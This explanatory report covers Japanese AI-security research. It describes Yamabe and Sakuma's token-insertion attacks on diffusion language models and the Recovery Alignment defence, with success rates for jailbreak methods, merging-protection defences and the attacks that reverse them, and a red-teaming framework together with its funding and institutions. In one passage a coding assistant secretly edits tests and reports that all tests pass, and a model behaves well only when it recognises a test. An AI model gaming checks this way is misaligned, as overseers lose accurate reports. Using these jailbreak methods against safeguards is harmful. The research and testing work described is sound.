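Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with a reply that is all blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest again. It never changes a token it has kept. In the main tests in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025), the model wrote 128-token replies in 128 steps, so it kept about one new token per step.

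They found that if a token that goes along with a harmful request appears early in this process, the rest of the reply tends to follow it, even in a model trained to refuse. They tested LLaDA Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Inserting a single token from a harmful answer at the first step raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.0% to 17.3%.

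That attacker has to alter a half-written reply, which realistically only someone who runs the model or has unusual access to it could do. A second attacker, who could change only the prompt but used the model's parameters to optimise it, got harmful answers to 58.0% of the requests. Blocking access to the intermediate steps is therefore not enough to protect a model whose parameters are public.

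Yamabe and Sakuma trace the weakness to safety training, which always starts from a blank reply. The model never learns what to do once a reply has started badly. Their remedy, Recovery Alignment, teaches it to recover:

1. Take a harmful request and a harmful answer from an existing data set, and blank out most of the answer.
2. Let the model complete the reply from the remaining tokens.
3. Score the result for safety and usefulness with a reward model, and adjust the language model to raise the score.

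The training starts with few harmful tokens and gradually leaves more of them in place. Yamabe and Sakuma also ran the same training from blank replies only, to find out whether these tokens matter. The table gives the share of harmful answers from LLaDA Instruct.

| Test | Original model | Same training from blank replies | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
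| Intervention at step 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Intervention at step 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Intervention at step 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| Harmful template with blanks to fill (DiJA) | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| Optimised prompt | 58.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| Automatic rewording (PAIR) | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Gradual conversation (Crescendo) | 81.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| Disguised request (ReNeLLM) | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

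The comparison with blank replies is the best evidence for the method, because it shows that most of the protection against interventions comes from practising recovery. The method does little against disguised requests, presumably because the model does not recognise them as harmful and so does not change course. It also worked less well on MMaDA, which had no earlier safety training and still gave harmful answers in 70.0% of the DiJA tests.

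Several of these attacks adapt to the model they target, which makes the tests harder than a fixed list of prompts. But Yamabe and Sakuma report no attack designed specifically to defeat Recovery Alignment, so the tests only partly address the objection about adaptive attackers.

Training took about 16 hours on four H100 graphics processors, longer than simpler methods such as DPO take. LLaDA's average score on eleven general benchmarks barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%, but its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. When the training left too many harmful tokens in place, the model learned to produce meaningless replies that still earned a reward.

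Other researchers have since proposed defences that need no retraining. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, build on the finding that early harmful tokens steer the rest of the reply. Their method shifts the model's internal activity towards refusal while it writes, checks the first part of the reply, and blanks it out again if it looks unsafe. On LLaDA, this cut the average success rate of three attacks from 41.4% to 22.7%, but DiJA still succeeded 63.4% of the time. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, use the persistence of early tokens for defence. When signs of a refusal persist through the first steps, their method fixes those tokens in place so that the rest of the reply follows them.

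*A2D* (Jeung and colleagues, 2026), a defence developed in parallel with Recovery Alignment, has better results against DiJA. It trains the model to predict an end-of-text marker wherever it would otherwise continue a harmful passage. Jeung and colleagues report that DiJA's success rate on LLaDA fell from over 80% to 1.3%. The comparison with 35.7% under Recovery Alignment is only rough, because the two papers' test conditions may differ.

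### Unauthorised model merging

Many developers publish models that they have fine-tuned (trained further for a special task) from the same base model. Anyone can combine two of these models without training by adding both models' parameter changes to the base model. The merged model can usually do both tasks. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) wanted to stop "free-riders" from using merging to take a company's work in breach of its licence. The free-rider has the published parameters and another model from the same base, but little computing power. Watermarks can reveal such copying only after it has happened.

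Their defence changes a model's parameters without changing its outputs. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by 3 and then by 4, for a total of 12. The owner can replace these numbers with 30 and 0.4, and the total is still 12. If a free-rider averages the original pair with a similar model's 3 and 4, the merged network still multiplies by 12. Averaging the protected pair with 3 and 4 gives 16.5 and 2.2, which multiply to 36.3, so the merged network no longer works. The defence rescales parts of the network's attention layers in this way and shuffles the order of the neurons in other layers.

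RIKEN summarises the result as a drop in accuracy from about 98% to about 8% after merging. Wei and colleagues merged image classifiers for every pairing of seven tasks. On the owner's task, unprotected merged models scored between 67.5% and 99.8%, and protected ones between 0.5% and 13.5%. The protected merged models also failed on the free-rider's own task. For text classifiers built on Llama 2, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 21.4% on one data set and from 95.3% to 35.8% on another. The protection was weaker when developers had used a lightweight form of fine-tuning, with merged models still reaching 52.7% and 61.2% accuracy.

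Unlike Liu and colleagues or Yamabe and Sakuma, Wei and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. This free-rider compares the protected model with the public base model and undoes the changes before merging. They used a classifier for house numbers:

| Owner's defence | Free-rider's approach | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary merging | 84.1% |
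| Shuffling and rescaling | Ordinary merging | 7.1% |
| Shuffling and rescaling | Undo the changes first | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% of parameters set to zero | Undo the changes first | 64.4% |
| The same, with 10% of parameters set to zero | Train a copy on the model's answers | 82.3% |

The adaptive attack almost completely defeated the basic defence. Deleting a random tenth of the parameters helped, but reduced the owner's accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%. Wei and colleagues argue that training a copy is impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a new model. They also point out that the free-rider has to know their method to undo it.

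That last argument no longer holds, because Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that a free-rider can reverse this and similar defences without knowing which one the owner used. The attack works because fine-tuning changes a model so little that the public base model can still be used to work out the original arrangement of the parameters. In their tests, the attack raised average accuracy after merging from 5.5% to 66.4%, compared with 67.2% for unprotected models. The version with deleted parameters was hardly better at stopping it. They propose fine-tuning models so that parts of them move further from the base, which defeated their own attack.

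## The language-model testing project and his role in Japanese programmes

Sakuma's K Program project is meant to test a language model for many faults at once, whereas Recovery Alignment and the label-flipping attack each concern a single weakness. The grant number is JPMJKP24C3, according to the project's website, Institute of Science Tokyo's *Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models*. Red teaming means looking for a system's faults by attacking it as an adversary would. Sakuma's team wants to automate this for developers who get a model from elsewhere and can't easily check it themselves.

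### Why economic-security money pays for it

The K Program funds technologies that Japan needs to keep a firm position in the world over the medium and long term, according to JST's *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム（K Program）* (2025). The government sets the broad aims, ministries write "research concepts" to meet them, and JST funds projects under each concept. Sakuma's project falls under the concept on AI security. Tsutomu Matsumoto, the programme officer in charge, warns in JST's *人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立* that people may attack AI systems to stop them working properly, or misuse AI to disrupt society.

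JST does not explain why a test for, say, discriminatory answers is a matter of economic security. The most likely reason is that Japan depends on models trained elsewhere. Sakuma's project summary stresses that developers often use an outside model as it is, or adapt it with their own data, without being able to assess the risks. For example, a company that downloads a model cannot see whether somebody tampered with the preference data used to train it.

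JST took applications from November 2023 to February 2024 and announced the results that September in *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム（K Program）における新規採択課題の決定について* (2024). Matsumoto chose the projects with help from outside experts. They judged whether the goals suited the research concept, whether people in many fields could use the results, and whether the plan was sound, including its budget and safeguards for sensitive information. Sakuma was selected in the category for projects that build data foundations, as was Isao Echizen of NII, who works on faked media.

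The project's provisional title was then roughly "Security technology foundation for operating large generative models safely". The current title puts misalignment and red teaming first, but the summary hardly changed. JST also required the winners to rework their plans under Matsumoto's direction before starting, so Sakuma does not set the plan alone. The whole AI-security concept now covers six projects and has a budget of up to about 2.5 billion yen, but JST gives no figure for Sakuma's share.

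### One model through the four steps

Suppose an insurance company downloads an open model, trains it further on old letters to customers, and wants it to draft replies about claims. The framework sorts faulty answers into six types defined in Institute of Science Tokyo's *Data Foundation*. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Definition | What the insurer's model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Content contrary to fact | Give the wrong date for an earthquake |
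| Harmful information | Information that may help with dangerous or illegal acts | Explain how to stage a car accident |
| Discrimination | Discriminatory or biased content | Describe claimants of one nationality as likely fraudsters |
| Instruction violation | A response that breaks the instructions in the prompt | Promise payment after being told not to |
| License violation | Use of protected content in breach of its licence | Copy out pages of a commercial repair manual |
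| Leakage of personal information | Personal details that come from the training data | Reveal a past customer's address |

Institute of Science Tokyo's *Red Teaming Framework (RTF)* divides a test into four steps.

The insurer selects the model and the test conditions. The framework accepts models that run locally and models it can reach only through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers. The insurer should also submit the original model to find out what its own training changed.

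**Attack.** The framework sends the model prompts from two Japanese-language data foundations. People write the evaluation data foundation by hand. It contains ordinary questions that a model should answer correctly, questions likely to draw out a fault, sample answers to both, and notes on where and why an answer is faulty. The adversarial evaluation data foundation consists mainly of software modules that run attack algorithms to generate new prompts during the test. These include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injection, which inserts instructions that override the developer's. The insurer's model might get a plain question about hail damage, then a question with a false premise, then a request for help staging an accident, disguised as a film script.

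**Evaluate.** The framework judges each answer for misalignment. The team is building automatic detectors for this, and their accuracy matters a great deal when faults are rare. Suppose that 2% of the model's answers are faulty, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It then flags

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or 6.7% of all answers. That is more than three times the true rate, and almost three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The insurer could still compare two models if the detector made the same mistakes on both, but it could not take the percentage at face value.

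A dashboard visualises the results by category. It might show that the extra training left harmful answers as rare as before but made leaks of personal information more common. The insurer could then remove names and addresses from the letters and train the model again.

Leaks are harder to test for than the other faults. A general data set contains no information about the insurer's customers, so if the model produces an address, the answer alone does not show whether the address is real. Institute of Science Tokyo does not explain how the framework will deal with this. The insurer could plant letters from invented customers in its training data and check whether the attacks extract their details. Licence violations are similarly hard to test for, because the tester needs to know which licence applies to each text.

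The framework is only part of the project, which has five research goals:

1. Build and maintain a GPU computing environment that can train and evaluate advanced language models.
2. Develop automatic detection and evaluation of misalignment across many categories.
3. Build the adversarial data needed to test how models stand up to deliberate attacks.
4. Develop ways to prevent, suppress and control misalignment, with the aim of building safer models.
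5. Find out how misalignment arises, using the detectors to trace its causes.

The team plans to use the same two data foundations for several of these goals, including building safer models. It will have to set aside some of the data for testing, because a model trained on the test questions would look safer than it is.

### The record so far

The team's first year was short, because JST announced the project in September 2024 and the fiscal year ended the following March. Sakuma's annual report for that year says the team began buying a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, wrote guidelines for labelling misinformation and tested them with an annotation company. It also built a database of the literature on attacks against language models from nine major conferences (three on AI and machine learning, two on language processing and four on security), and designed a process for choosing which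 attacks to implement. The team was still discussing the framework's design and preparing specifications for a tender. Satoshi Hara, a professor at the University of Electro-Communications, is the main co-investigator.

There is no public report for fiscal 2025, no released version of the framework, and no published test results for any model. The grant partly funded the label-flipping paper by Kusaka and colleagues, but that paper doesn't use the framework, so it isn't evidence that the framework works.

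### Two senses of misalignment

Sakuma defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that departs from human expectations and ethics. The six types are much narrower, because they all concern what a model writes. AI safety researchers often use the word to mean that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model without such a goal can still give a false date because it lacks the correct information. A model that has one can also write accurate, lawful and polite answers for as long as that serves the goal.

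JST's own research-strategy centre separates the two kinds of problem. Its 2026 survey of AI risks, *AIリスク対策技術*, lists harmful content under misuse, belief in false answers under mistaken use, and infringement of copyright and privacy in training data under model building. Another row covers unexpected behaviour and loss of control, and contains "inappropriate subgoals" and superintelligence. Most of Sakuma's six types fit easily into the other rows, and none is specifically about unexpected behaviour or loss of control.

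Instruction violation comes closest. Suppose a programming assistant has to make software pass its tests, and it secretly edits the tests. If the prompt forbade this, the assistant has violated an instruction. But a tester who reads only its final message, "all tests now pass", sees a true statement. To catch the fault, the tester has to check how the assistant changed the files. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is even harder to catch with a fixed set of prompts and answers.

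This matters more as companies give models tools. A subcommittee of JAI-Trust, a Japanese benchmark project, argues in *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み* (2026) that agents which operate external tools on their own carry different security risks from chatbots. It has begun by translating foreign test data for agents into Japanese. Sakuma's framework covers prompt injection, a serious danger for agents, but its published design describes judging a model's responses and does not mention checking its actions.

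The narrow scope has practical advantages. People can agree fairly well on whether an answer reveals an address, but establishing a model's goals is much harder. The six types also cover faults for which an insurer could face complaints or lawsuits now. The team plans to add more types before the project ends, and research on how misalignment arises could in principle extend to unintended goals. For now, a good result on all six types would show how a model answers these prompts but would provide little evidence about its goals.

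### What secrecy protects

The team keeps the amount of data, the evaluation procedures and the attack algorithms off its website to prevent what it calls "adaptive evasion". The concern is reasonable, because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer in general.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, which vary by item. Knowing the amount of data would be of little help to a cheat, but readers need it to interpret a score. Suppose that the original model leaks information on 2% of the relevant prompts and the insurer's version on 5%. With 100 prompts each, the models fail two and five times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts each, they fail 200 and 500 times, and chance becomes an implausible explanation. The insurer may see these numbers on its dashboard, but outsiders cannot judge the test without them.

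Hiding the algorithms gives limited protection, because the team is choosing them from published papers. A developer could train a model against all the well-known attacks in those papers, and if the resistance carried over to new prompts, the model would be safer. There is a stronger case for hiding the exact prompts and scoring rules. Generating prompts during the test already helps, since there is no fixed list to memorise.

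AI developers and researchers started JAI-Trust in autumn 2025, and it came under J-AISI in fiscal 2026 (Satoshi Sekine, *JAI-Trust 日本の生成AIの安全性とセキュリティーのベンチマーク構築プロジェクト*, 2026). Sekine argues that no organisation should set the standards alone. In *評価プラットフォーム* (2026), the project's platform subcommittee compared four designs for the evaluation platform. One is to publish the data and tools, which is the most transparent option but lets developers train on the questions. Another is to have users upload their models, which makes comparison easy but rules out models available only through an API. A third is to connect a server to a model that the user runs, which takes work to set up.

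The subcommittee built a prototype of the fourth design. A program on the user's computer requests one prompt at a time from a server and sends back the model's answer. The server mixes in dummy prompts so that the user cannot tell which ones count, and returns only an overall result. In May 2026 the members were still debating whether fairness should take priority over transparency. They also noted that MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers a public practice test and an official test with hidden data. Sakuma's team could do the same, and also publish how often its detectors agree with human judges.

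### How it compares with J-AISI's tools

J-AISI already offers a manual and a free tool for similar work. Its *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025) sets out 15 steps, from forming a red team to checking that fixes have worked. Testers identify risks and plan attacks for a particular system, attack the model with prompts, and then attack the system as a whole. For the insurer, an attack on the whole system could involve hiding an instruction in a repair estimate that the system reads when it handles a claim. According to the guide, a well-tested model does not make the system around it safe. Sakuma's framework, as described so far, tests the model rather than the whole system.

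The guide also advises testers to set the number of attempts and the criterion for success, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time and an attack that fails once may succeed later. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Even with repeated attempts, failed attacks do not prove that a system is safe, and neither does a dashboard in Sakuma's framework that shows no problems.

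J-AISI released its evaluation tool in September 2025 with its code and data sets, so anyone can inspect or adapt them. A company task force has since discussed how to improve the tool. One concern in J-AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026) is AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it. Sakuma's ordinary questions could help identify such AI, because a model that refuses everything would fail them.

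| | Sakuma's framework | J-AISI's guide | J-AISI's tool | JAI-Trust platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Automated attacks on a submitted model | Instructions for a red team | Ready-made safety tests | Shared benchmark for comparing models |
| Test material | Mostly hidden | Written for each system | Public | Hidden, under the current prototype |
| Status | No public release found | Revised March 2025 | Released September 2025 | Prototype in May 2026 |

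The framework's distinctive contribution would be its attack modules together with detailed Japanese annotations. Until the team publishes results, outsiders cannot tell whether it finds faults that J-AISI's free tool misses.

### Sakuma's place in Japanese programmes

Sakuma leads state-funded research. There is no evidence that he sets AI policy or runs evaluations for the government. Other bodies do that work, and his links to them are mostly indirect.

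J-AISI supports the government by studying AI safety and developing evaluation methods and standards. Its director, Akiko Murakami, calls it a "public third-party body" in her *主催者挨拶* (2026). According to its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart, and one of its future aims is to be able to carry out evaluations itself. The Cabinet Office's *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待* (2026) records that the prime minister told ministers in December 2025 to work towards a staff of 200. Given these plans, J-AISI might well want a framework like Sakuma's, but neither side has announced that J-AISI will use it.

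RIKEN is one of J-AISI's five partner institutions, along with NICT, NII, AIST and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which hosts J-AISI's secretariat. Institute of Science Tokyo, where Sakuma runs the K Program project, is not a partner. J-AISI's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025) lists 20 pieces of work by the partners, but not his K Program project. Its entry on automated red teaming describes work by J-AISI and NII.

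One of RIKEN's entries, on the principles of adversarial attacks, cites three papers without naming their authors. Two match work by Sakuma's group: the method for explaining a classifier's decisions that he presented in his 2022 lecture, and a paper he co-authored on reversible adversarial examples. It is unclear whether the third, a study of how voice-assistant apps collect personal information, comes from his team. The entry shows that RIKEN counts his group's research towards the partnership, but there is no record of his holding a post at J-AISI, and he is not listed as a member of JAI-Trust's platform subcommittee.

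Sakuma is not among the ten listed members of the communications ministry's AI Security Subcommittee, but two researchers connected to his work are. Tatsuya Mori of Waseda University is a visiting scientist in Sakuma's RIKEN team and led a grant on attacks against automated driving, with Sakuma as a co-investigator. Seira Hidano of KDDI Research leads another of the K Program's AI-security projects, which organises knowledge about the field.

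Sakuma's university profile lists only one committee, on identity management and privacy technology, for the standards group ISO SC27/WG5. J-AISI takes part in a different committee, SC 42, which is the main international committee for AI standards.
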